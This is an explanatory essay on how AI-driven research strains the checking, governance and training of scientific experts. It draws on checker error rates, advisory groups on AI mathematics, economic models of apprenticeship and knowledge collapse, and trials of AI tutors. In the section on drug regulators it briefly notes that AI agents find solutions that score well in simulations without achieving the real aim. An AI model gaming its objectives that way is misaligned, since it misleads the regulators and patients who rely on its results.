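Even a good checker can let through many wrong results if most of what it receives is wrong. Suppose an automated checker passes 95 percent of correct results and 10 percent of wrong ones. If it receives 1,000 results and more than half are wrong, it will pass more than 50 wrong results.

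| Share of results that are correct | Correct results passed | Wrong results passed | Share of passed results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 475 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 190 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 30% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but the error rate could rise from 2.6 to 30 percent if a laboratory tests it on routine work and then uses it on more ambitious work. AI makes this more likely, because easy attempts encourage people to try problems where most attempts fail. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. With so many hard problems, the reliability of the published results depends heavily on how well the company separated the successes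 from the failures.

A second checker with the same accuracy, whose mistakes were independent of the first checker's, would cut the error rate in the bottom row from 30 percent to about 4 percent. If it made exactly the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 30 percent.

People can find out which row they are in by having experts carefully check 30 of the passed results, chosen at random. The experts should expect to find fewer than one wrong result in the top row and about nine in the bottom row. At three days each, this takes 90 working days instead of the 2,340 needed to check all 780 passed results in the top row. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend audits of this kind, with published error rates and a new audit whenever the AI models change. The experts do have to be good at spotting errors, though. If they noticed only a third of the wrong results, they would find about three in the bottom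 row and estimate the error rate at 10 percent.

### How many people checking needs

Spending three days on every paper that arXiv received in September would take about 6,000 people working full-time. If AI raised the number of papers tenfold, it would take 60,000, more than twice the 25,000 experts who might set research goals across all subjects in the United States. If people audited one in twenty of those papers and left the rest to machines, the work would take only 3,000 people, or about an eighth of the 25,000 experts' time. All of science would require more, because arXiv covers only some fields, and some results, such as the safety of a new drug, are too important to check by sampling. Still, checking would greatly increase the number of scientists a society needs only if people insisted on reading every paper.

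Extra scientists won't help if they have no reason to check AI's work. About one in 277 biomedical papers published in early 2026 cited a source that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers described by Retraction Watch. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute, so those authors didn't lack the expertise to check. Similarly, in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, firms that don't bear the consequences of their mistakes cut spending on checking to the minimum. Penalties can give authors a reason to check. In May, arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI text, such as invented references (ETV Bharat, 2026).

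Knowledge of the field matters for harder checks. Cecilia Garraffo, the Harvard astronomer who received an impressive but hollow paper from Claude, recognised that it was hollow because she knew the existing work on black holes. One case can't show how much experience helps, and the poor record of human reviewers suggests that it doesn't help without enough time. Sampling reduces the hours people spend checking, but not the range of subjects they have to know. A topologist can't audit immunology, so every subfield needs some people who could recognise a wrong result, even if they read very few papers. Until now, people have learned to do this largely by making and correcting their own mistakes in the kind of junior work that AI is taking over.

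## Scientific experts who can govern AI-driven research

An expert who finds a mistake in an AI's work can do little about it alone. Governments, funders, companies and scientific societies decide which experiments may go ahead, which products to approve, how far to trust a particular model, who answers for errors and who may use the best systems. They rely on scientists to explain what is at stake.

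### What the decisions require

An adviser judging a dangerous experiment has to estimate what its result would let other people do. This is true even in mathematics. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, accepts that a technique for breaking the encryption behind online commerce could legitimately stay secret, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). An adviser would have to work out whether the technique breaks keys as long as the ones banks use, or only much shorter ones. AI that can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis could probably do this better than most people. In biology, the adviser also needs to know how hard the remaining laboratory steps are and how careful the people doing them will be. Much of that knowledge is tacit, so an AI adviser has less to go on.

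Drug regulators are likely to face pressure to accept cheaper evidence. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubles every nine years, and that AI will suggest more ideas than laboratories can test. A company might offer old health records or a simulation instead of a trial. Records show which treatments and outcomes went together, but usually can't establish that one caused the other. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in them without achieving the real aim. A regulator's adviser therefore has to know where a simulation differs from the human body. An AI adviser could list the known differences, but neither it nor a person could find the unknown ones without new measurements.

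Evaluating a model takes someone who knows what good work in the field looks like. When AI agents attempted two unpublished research questions, the scientists who had already answered those questions were best placed to grade the attempts. AI can mark tests with checkable answers, but it is a less reliable judge of open-ended research because it may share the weaknesses that the test is meant to find.

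Responsibility for errors is harder to assign when many contributors share the work, and Tomašev and colleagues expect research tasks to move along chains of people and AI agents in different institutions. An AI could search the logs and find where an error began, but an investigator must also judge whether a competent scientist would have noticed it, which takes experience of normal practice in the field. An AI can advise on that judgement, but nobody can sue or dismiss it if its advice is wrong. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, advises authors to understand a paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, whatever the result of checks by Lean or an AI reviewer.

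Scientists have long had to share scarce equipment. At CERN, a research board decides who uses the Large Hadron Collider, with advice from scientific committees. Bridson asked why AI companies should decide who uses their tools, and by what criteria. An AI adviser may soon rank research proposals as well as a committee does. But access also involves fairness between countries and institutions, and a rejected applicant would have little reason to trust a ranking by the company's own model.

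### Why skill is not enough

A company scientist may understand a result better than anyone else, but their salary, shares and colleagues may depend on it. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its AI has designed a virus that kills tumours and can't spread between people. If every specialist in such viruses works for AI companies, the regulator can't tell whether an important safety test is missing. It can only believe the company or refuse permission, with no good way to choose. Even an honest company would have this problem, because outsiders couldn't know that it was honest.

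An AI adviser can give a regulator expertise without much independence, because a company trained it and can change it. A rival company's model would help with faults specific to one company, but AI companies also share interests, such as avoiding expensive regulation. Models that anyone can download and run would be more independent. Infobae reports that the Fields medallist Martin Hairer doubts they are an alternative, because they don't compete with the most advanced models. They may still be good enough to find many errors, though a weaker model can misjudge a stronger one's work.

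Outside specialists have successfully questioned AI results when companies published the full text. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof did not match its Lean version. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Francesco Fournier-Facio, another Cambridge mathematician, studied an OpenAI result in group theory as if a person had written it. He and some colleagues found that it combined existing ideas and was less novel than it first appeared, as Scientific American reports.

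### Academic access to frontier models

Outside experts also need their own AI, because reading hundreds of long papers unaided would take years. Many already have access to it. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, reports that 68 percent used it to develop research ideas. Because the study included only users, it is weak evidence about scientists in general. The Purdue experiment is better evidence of what a small academic team can do with ordinary AI subscriptions.

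R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* reports that in 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free access, as part of $250 million in support for outside science through 2027. In November OpenAI announced an expansion to 200,000 on its *Science* page. The free access resembles a subscription that costs about $200 a month, according to Srugim's *OpenAI מחלקת מנוי חינם לעשרות אלפים*. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October, which over 21 working days is roughly 250 times the monthly subscription price, although a subscription can include more computing than its price would normally buy.

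Large projects are even harder to afford. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort generated about 130 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $1.3 million. The AI for Math Fund, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, gives at most $1 million per project, according to the Human Computation Institute, one of its grantees.

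Universities also cannot buy equal access, because the companies keep their strongest models for internal use. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, points out that no institution in her native Romania can even apply to use the models that OpenAI and Anthropic are offering some researchers, and says most countries are in the same position. Srugim also describes a worry that free subscriptions will make scientists more dependent on OpenAI, which still keeps its models' weights and training data closed. An academic who relies on a company's gift may find it harder to criticise the company, even if the gift has no conditions.

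### How mathematics responded in autumn 2026

Mathematicians had anticipated some of these problems. In March 2026, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, recommended protecting the field's intellectual autonomy and building infrastructure for academic needs. The Leiden Declaration aimed for a level playing field between universities and companies, according to Scientific American. The American Mathematical Society also has an Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community.

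The Navier–Stokes announcement in September made the matter urgent. Besides the Fields medallists' statement, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society sent its president an open letter, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model whose training began on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

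OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead created an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join, according to the group's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. AGMAI has nine unpaid members, publishes its recommendations and has no power over any company's decisions. Rai reports that members can criticise OpenAI publicly but will not advise it on how quickly to advance its internal mathematical research. The group's remit therefore left out much of what had worried the 42 Fellows.

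In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says members signed nothing that limits what they can say, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides the members' technical support. Hairer expects companies to ignore some of their advice or use it for publicity, but thinks mathematicians can hardly complain about bad practice if they refuse to explain how to do better. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that if companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to explain them.

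Three of the nine members may also have a conflict of interest, because they work at the Institute for Advanced Study or the École normale supérieure in Paris, which Srugim names among the first institutions in OpenAI's free-access programme. This doesn't seem to have made the group reluctant to challenge AI companies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

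For companies that continue anyway, AGMAI recommends:

- citing earlier work and writing proofs in a readable form
- putting results in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls
- publishing the prompts, running time and estimated cost
- reporting how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- paying for efforts to understand the results, with existing nonprofits choosing the recipients

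OpenAI released its 722 papers a week later in its own GitHub repository, and announced three more major results on 26 October. The Association for Human Mathematics accused the company of ignoring the central point of AGMAI's advice, according to The Indian Express. The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

The advice about money fared better. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, a large funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic, which each committed $5 million. The foundation will choose the recipients. Anthropic's share includes cash, computing and access to its Claude models, according to its statement in NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). Even if all $15 million went to studying the 722 papers, each paper would get about $21,000, enough for about five weeks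 of a researcher's time at $200,000 a year. The programme also has to cover other results, workshops and training in the use of AI.

Companies still choose some of the experts themselves. Terence Tao told The Observer that Anthropic pays mathematicians to write up its models' solutions, which lets the company decide who writes the paper. For the October results, OpenAI asked outside scientists to organise groups to study a result and advise on its release. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls these scientists "shepherds". Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* reports that they are unpaid and sign no confidentiality agreements, and that OpenAI claims no academic credit for its models' discoveries. The group for the Exponential Time Hypothesis includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan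 Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis.

These terms are good for the people involved but don't help anyone else. One October result was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI announced the proof but kept the text private while five physicists decided what to do. Hindustan Times reports that they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. That was reasonable, but announcing the result before releasing the proof left other scientists with a claim they couldn't test.

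Bridson, Caraiani and Hairer raised their complaints around the Royal Society's meeting on 29 October, which more than 300 people attended. Infobae reported that the meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies. Many mathematicians were skilled and independent, but none of them could make a company publish a proof, slow down or share its best model. Training more mathematicians would not have changed that. A law requiring disclosure might have, although someone would then need the expertise to understand what the companies disclosed.

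### Hundreds of experts or tens of thousands

The main objection to training scientists for governance is that governance needs so few of them. AGMAI has nine members, and five physicists are handling the Yang–Mills proof. The estimate for goal-setting assumed 500 subfields and 30-year careers. Under the same assumptions, a panel of nine for each subfield would need only 150 new experts a year, or about 0.3 percent of the doctorates now awarded annually in the United States.

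But universities can't train only the 150 who will turn out well. We have little data on what share of trained scientists develop the necessary judgement, and grant success rates don't measure it. The AI for Math Fund, for instance, chose 29 projects from 280 applications, but so many applications were good that its donor doubled the funding.

Suppose one doctoral graduate in thirty has good enough judgement, and half of those stay independent of AI companies. A subfield that trains three people a year would then produce 90 graduates in 30 years. On average, three of them would have good enough judgement, and 1.5 of those would also be independent. If graduates who meet both conditions turn up at random, the chance that a subfield with an average of *m* has none is e^(−m), which is 22 percent when *m* is 1.5.

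| Doctorates per subfield each year | All doctorates each year (share of today's US total) | Average independent experts per subfield | Subfields out of 500 with none | Subfields with fewer than three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 (3%) | 1.5 | 112 | 404 |
| 10 | 5,000 (9%) | 5 | 3 | 62 |
| 20 | 10,000 (17%) | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, there are 750 independent experts in total, but more than a hundred subfields have none. About 10,000 doctorates a year would give almost every subfield at least three. The objection is therefore right that governance can't justify training as many scientists as today, but wrong that a few hundred experts would be enough. The need may be smaller than the table suggests, because experts can also cover neighbouring subfields.

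A crisis could require more experts. Hundreds or thousands of experts are trying to understand Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Nobody's safety depends on how quickly they finish, but people's safety might if they were studying a new way to break encryption.

The share who stay independent is the least certain number. VietNamNet reports that three mathematics students at MIT surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians and found that about 76 percent had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and some of those who are less likely to stay may still do so. But if only a quarter of the good experts stayed independent, instead of half, the bottom row would require 20,000 doctorates a year, about a third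 of today's total.

Funders could make the shortage worse. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (Trotta, 2026) warns that universities may replace doctoral posts with much cheaper credits for running AI agents on commercial platforms. The money would then go to the companies that need oversight, and fewer people would learn enough to oversee them.

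## Training new experts when AI does the junior work

AI-driven research requires experts to set its goals, check its results and govern it, and people have mostly become experts by doing junior work. As AI takes over that work, it may make experts more valuable while removing the main way people become experts.

Supervisors have a financial reason to use AI instead of training students. An American doctoral fellowship costs $53,000 a year, while the AI subscriptions used to produce the Purdue agents' draft papers cost $9,600. A supervisor who mainly wants papers will be tempted to choose the subscriptions, and nobody will notice the resulting shortage of experts until today's experts retire.

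Some companies already seem to be making this choice. The economist Luis Garicano told Epoch AI that a McKinsey partner had described AI doing the research and slides that junior consultants used to do. He also discussed a study of about 62 million workers, which found that junior employment had dropped in occupations exposed to AI, mostly because firms hired fewer people, while senior employment kept growing. Economists at the Federal Reserve had not found the effect in national data, and neither source covers doctoral students.

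Economists have modelled three ways in which training could break down. Trainees may lose the means to pay for it, learn from worse mentors, or stop making the effort to learn.

### Paying for training with work

A firm that teaches an employee a general skill loses the benefit if a rival hires the employee. The economist Gary Becker concluded that firms won't pay for such training unless workers cover the cost. Junior staff usually cover it with their labour. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, and the associate learns the trade by doing it.

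In *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), Garicano and Rayo worked out how an expert would run such an exchange to make the most money. The trainee has no savings and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so the expert teaches a little at a time and keeps whatever the trainee produces during training. But the trainee can leave at any time and earn a living from what they have learned, so the expert must always hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile.

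Let *y* be the yearly output of a fully trained graduate, *r* the discount rate and *T* the length of training in years. A trainee with *s* years to go can leave and earn their current output for good, or stay, earn nothing for *s* years and then earn *y* for good. Staying is worth e^(−rs) times as much as earning *y* from today. The trainee's current output can therefore be at most *y*e^(−rs), or they will leave. Output starts at *y*e^(−rT) and grows at the rate *r*. Growth and discounting cancel out, so each year of the trainee's work is worth the same to the expert at the start of training, and the total is

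T × y × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the expert more years of free work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level. The total is highest when *T* is 1/*r*. The trainee then starts at *y*/e, or about 37 percent of a graduate's output, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The expert has to teach that first portion for free, because a trainee who knows nothing has nothing to give in return. Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/e rule in the version they published in 2017.

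Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to the exchange. A trainee who is worse than AI has no labour worth selling, so the expert must bring the trainee past AI's level before receiving anything in return. This makes no difference if AI's level is below the 37 percent at which the expert wanted to start anyway. Garicano and Rayo define the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. When this ratio is above e, careers are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI, and training lasts as long as it did. Below e, training gets shorter because the expert has less knowledge left to sell.

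Applying the 2013 formula to a graduate who produces $300,000 a year, with a discount rate of 10 percent, shows how much the ratio matters:

| Output of a novice just able to beat AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value of the trainee's work to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3 | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| $150,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $1.04 million |
| $250,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | $0.46 million |

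At a ratio of 3, the expert starts the trainee at about $110,000, which is already above AI's level. At a ratio of 2, the expert has to give away more knowledge at the start, and training is 31 percent shorter, but the expert loses only 6 percent of the value. A ratio below e is therefore a warning, but training can still continue. It stops when the trainee's work is worth less than the cost of taking them on. If a trainee cost the expert $500,000 in lost time and mistakes, the expert would still train people at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.2. Garicano (2025) also warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the danger is greatest where bringing in new people costs a lot.

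AI can raise the ratio too. If it made the graduate in the bottom row productive enough to earn $750,000, the ratio would return to 3. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor and the ceiling. In research, the floor has been rising very quickly. As AI approaches the level of a fully trained scientist, the ratio falls towards 1, so this way of paying for training would fail some time before AI caught up with experts. People would still need experts in the meantime, and afterwards for as long as they wanted human judgement on AI's work.

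### Fewer places with the best mentors

Training can also get worse while every novice still has a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models an economy in which people are novices for the first half of their lives and experts for the second. Each working expert runs a project with *N* routine tasks. Machines do *I* of them, and the expert hires *N* − *I* novices to do the rest. A novice who works beside an expert learns all of the expert's tacit knowledge and later becomes equally skilled.

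Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each working expert hires five novices. Only the best fifth of experts can then find novices, because novices want to learn from them and they can make the most of the help. If machines take over the work of one of the five novices, each working expert hires four, and the top quarter of experts work instead of the top fifth. All the novices are still employed, but one in five now learns from an expert who previously wasn't good enough to teach anyone.

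The damage builds up because those novices become weaker mentors. The size of the effect depends on how rare great experts are. If doubling the level of skill leaves a sixteenth as many experts above it, then in Ide's model skill grows by a factor of (*N* − *I*)^(1/4) each generation. Skill therefore grows 50 percent per generation with five novices per expert and 41 percent with four. If a generation lasts 30 years, going from five novices to four lowers annual growth from 1.3 to 1.2 percent. Automating the task raises output immediately, but the slower growth would cancel a one-off gain of 10 percent within two generations.

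Novices would pay to keep their places with the best mentors, since the training raises their income for the rest of their lives. But they have no savings, and a bank can't repossess tacit knowledge if they default on a loan. They can offer only their labour, which automation makes less useful to the mentors they most want to learn from. They can accept lower wages to make up for this, but only down to zero.

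Ide also describes how automation could improve training. If AI saves experts enough supervision time for each to run two projects with four novices per project, the best experts will teach eight people instead of five, and their skills will spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better. That evidence is thin, because nobody has tracked where the displaced novices go, and there are only press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The evidence that mentors matter is firmer. Ide cites a study of a large American company whose offices closed and later reopened. Younger engineers who sat with experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

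In science, the same thing could happen if leading laboratories each took five students instead of eight and gave the remaining work to AI agents. The other three students would find places in weaker laboratories, so a government that counted doctorates would see no change.

### When accurate advice replaces learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens to a community's shared knowledge if AI gives people good advice about their own problems. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as what is wrong with one patient. In its model, knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge.

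A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about the patient and also a little about the disease, and some of that knowledge reaches other doctors. The doctor makes the effort for the patient's sake, without considering the benefit to other doctors. An AI that gives an accurate diagnosis removes much of the reason for the effort. The patient does at least as well as before, but other doctors no longer learn anything from the case.

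Acemoglu and colleagues measure shared knowledge by its precision *X*, which is higher when the community's best estimate is closer to the truth. Everyone's effort together adds an amount *E* each period. The world also changes, so old knowledge becomes less accurate by an amount Σ²:

1/X_next = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

If Σ² is 0.05 and effort, *E*, is 1, shared general knowledge, *X*, stays at 4. If AI cuts *E* to 0.5 and *E* stays there, *X* gradually falls to about 2.9. But effort is also less useful when people share less general knowledge, so they make even less effort, and *X* falls further.

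Acemoglu and colleagues find that shared knowledge can collapse completely only if a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4 percent. At that rate, a 10 percent fall in the reward would cut effort by more than a third. Even then, a community that starts with plenty of shared knowledge can keep it while AI's advice is fairly inaccurate. Once the advice is accurate enough, the community loses its knowledge however much it started with. They conclude that people may be best off with AI of intermediate accuracy, and that regulators could protect learning by deliberately making its advice less accurate. Better ways of pooling what people learn help in every case.

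Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the danger is real but doubt that it leads to catastrophe. Their most important objection is that nobody has measured how much AI changes the effort people make. People also make an effort out of curiosity, professional pride or obligation. They might use the time AI saves to work on harder problems, which could add more to shared knowledge than the easy ones did. Kallel and El Louadi also think governments are very unlikely to make AI less accurate on purpose.

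The best real-world evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This fits the prediction that people will stop adding to shared knowledge when AI solves their problems. But as Kallel and El Louadi point out, programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private conversations, where researchers can't measure it.

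They also object that, in the main model, AI can't produce general knowledge. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make this objection much stronger, at least for research. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI generates new data. Some shared knowledge then survives even if people stop learning, though the community can still lose much of it. For science, their warning is therefore more convincing about people's understanding than about the number of results.

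Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model leaves out older people. Everyone in the model makes the same choice about effort and then disappears, whereas real communities include experienced people who pass on knowledge because they care about their students or their field. AI advice doesn't weaken that motive. If such people added a fixed amount of knowledge in every period, the total could never fall to zero.

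Robbins is right about the mathematics, but the amount that survives may be small. In the example above, if experienced people supplied 0.2 a period and everyone else stopped, *X* would settle at about 1.9, less than half its original level. Experienced people also began as novices, so a field that trained nobody for 30 years would run out of experienced people.

### How well the models fit a publicly funded doctorate

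The idea that trainees must provide labour in exchange for training applies much more to some doctoral students than to others. A research assistant's stipend usually comes from the supervisor's grant, so the supervisor can compare the student directly with AI. Students with their own fellowships take up the supervisor's time but don't need a stipend from the grant, so they can be worth taking on even if they can't yet outperform AI.

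Public money can therefore solve much of the problem that Garicano and Rayo describe. Rayo lists public grants and loans as possible remedies but notes that they are costly. American taxpayers already pay for this kind of training in medicine. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, helps to cover hospitals' costs of training new doctors, as Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* explains. Whether doctoral places survive is then largely a political choice. But a subsidy guarantees only that the place exists, and the supervisor can still give all the instructive work to AI and leave the student to watch.

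The threshold of e is even less reliable for doctorates than for law firms. In Garicano and Rayo's model, trainees can leave with everything they have learned, but a doctoral student who leaves in the fourth year doesn't get the degree. This gives the supervisor leverage that the expert in the model doesn't have. Supervisors also have reasons besides free labour to train students. Many enjoy teaching, and a student who becomes a well-known scientist adds to the supervisor's reputation.

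Ide's model fits doctoral admissions well. Far more people want to join famous laboratories than can, and because funders set the stipend, applicants can't offer to work for less. Its least realistic assumption is that a novice becomes an exact copy of one mentor. Doctoral students also learn from other members of the laboratory, from published work and from their own experiments, and some become much better than their supervisors. A place in a weaker laboratory therefore probably harms a student less than the model implies.

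Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model fits doctors and programmers better than scientists. It depends on the assumption that people get no reward for adding to shared knowledge, but scientists publish to get that reward, and a doctoral thesis has to contain something new. Students still have an incentive to skip the learning, though, because a student who needs a paper by a deadline gets the same credit whether they understood the analysis or AI did it for them.

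### Learning with AI, then working without it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), is the most direct experiment on how AI affects a technical skill. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to all of them. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent, and the others averaged 67 percent. Those with AI finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

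The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking AI's work. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who had it do the writing or debugging scored below 40 percent on average, while those who asked about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote scored 65 percent or more. But the participants chose how to use it, so the people who asked good questions may simply have been better learners.

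The 17-point gap is about 0.74 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). An experiment with 26 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the true harm may be considerably smaller.

*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) discusses two experiments in which AI improved students' work but not their learning. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam where nobody had AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints written with teachers' help and held back the answers did even better in practice, and about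 as well in the exam as the students without AI. Fan and colleagues found that university students who used ChatGPT improved their essays more but didn't learn more about the subject.

AI can also teach people while they work. Garicano describes a study of 5,179 customer-support agents at a software firm. An AI assistant suggested replies based on what the best agents did, and the newest agents became 34 percent more productive. They also learned faster, and Garicano told Epoch AI that they seemed to have kept some of the skill when the assistant was off. The assistant apparently passed on some of the best agents' tacit knowledge. Support agents see similar problems many times a day and quickly find out whether a reply worked, so this kind of learning is much easier for them than for researchers.

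### Losing a skill that people already have

People who trained before AI may lose skills by relying on it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

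That is a fall of about a fifth, among 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to AI at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, human experts who do research only when they audit a small sample of AI's work may gradually get worse at it, even if they have long experience.

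### Trials of AI tutors

AI tutors are the best case for AI in education because they are meant to teach rather than finish the task for the student. Three randomised trials that appeared in 2026 gave very different results.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports on Google DeepMind's test of its Gemini tutor. Students who used the tutor for eight weeks in teacher-led lessons scored 0.26 standard deviations higher in mathematics, which is more than they would typically gain in a year. That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile of the class. Stronger students gained the most. The company was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

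In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found that the learning site Khan Academy produced only small gains, about the same with an AI tutor as without one. *One Click Away* reports that students seldom used the tutor. The trial therefore shows how hard it is to get children to use a tutor, but it provides little evidence of how much a tutor helps those who do.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues studied 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. This is the most worrying result for doctoral training, because the students were adults and the tutor was part of their course.

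### Help that teaches and help that replaces practice

Across these studies, AI did the most harm when it did the reasoning that learners were supposed to practise. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot could copy its answers, while those whose chatbot gave hints had to work out the solution themselves. The programmers who asked for explanations still had to understand the library. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this kind of effort productive struggle and warns that scientists who lead laboratories will still need the deep understanding it produces.

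Someone also has to make sure that students struggle with the work. Teachers led the lessons in Sierra Leone, and the designers of the Turkish tutor kept it from giving away answers. The American university's results show that a tool meant for teaching isn't enough. Students under pressure have good reasons to take the quickest route, especially graduate students with deadlines.

A harder problem is finding suitable work for beginners. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models firms whose juniors used to start with routine tasks and move up to difficult ones. Once AI does all the routine tasks, juniors can become experts only by doing the hardest work, where AI fails. Beginners do this work badly, so training them lowers the quality of the firm's work. A doctoral student in the same position would begin with a problem that AI can't solve and might produce nothing useful for several years.

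Universities can also ask students to redo work that AI has already done, which firms usually can't, just as medical students dissect bodies whose anatomy is well known. This produces less new research, but beginners don't have to start with the hardest problems. A student could analyse a dataset alone, then compare the result with the AI's and find out why they differ. No trial has tested whether this would teach research judgement as well as real projects do.

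### How far the evidence is from a doctorate

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment took their quiz the same day, and the trial in Sierra Leone lasted eight weeks, but a doctorate takes years. Early harm might disappear as people keep practising, or it might grow if each new skill depends on earlier ones.

The tests also had known answers. None of these studies measured whether AI affected people's research taste or their ability to notice when a result looks wrong. The colonoscopy study comes closest, because the doctors were looking for something that might not be there, but they had finished training long before.

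A direct trial of how AI access affects research training would be slow. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations reliably, researchers would need to follow about 350 doctoral students, half of them with restricted access to AI, for more than five years. By then the AI would have changed considerably. A quicker test would give second-year students papers with planted errors and count how many errors they found without help. This would not measure research taste, but universities could have results within a year or two.

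### What doctoral researchers are willing to hand over

In May and June 2025, the journal *Nature* asked 3,785 doctoral students in 107 countries how comfortable they were using AI for five research tasks. Angelini and Lyrvall analysed the responses. More than half of the students used AI for their research daily or weekly.

| Task | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 31% |
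| Tracking literature | 43% | 35% |
| Writing a research article | 31% | 50% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% |

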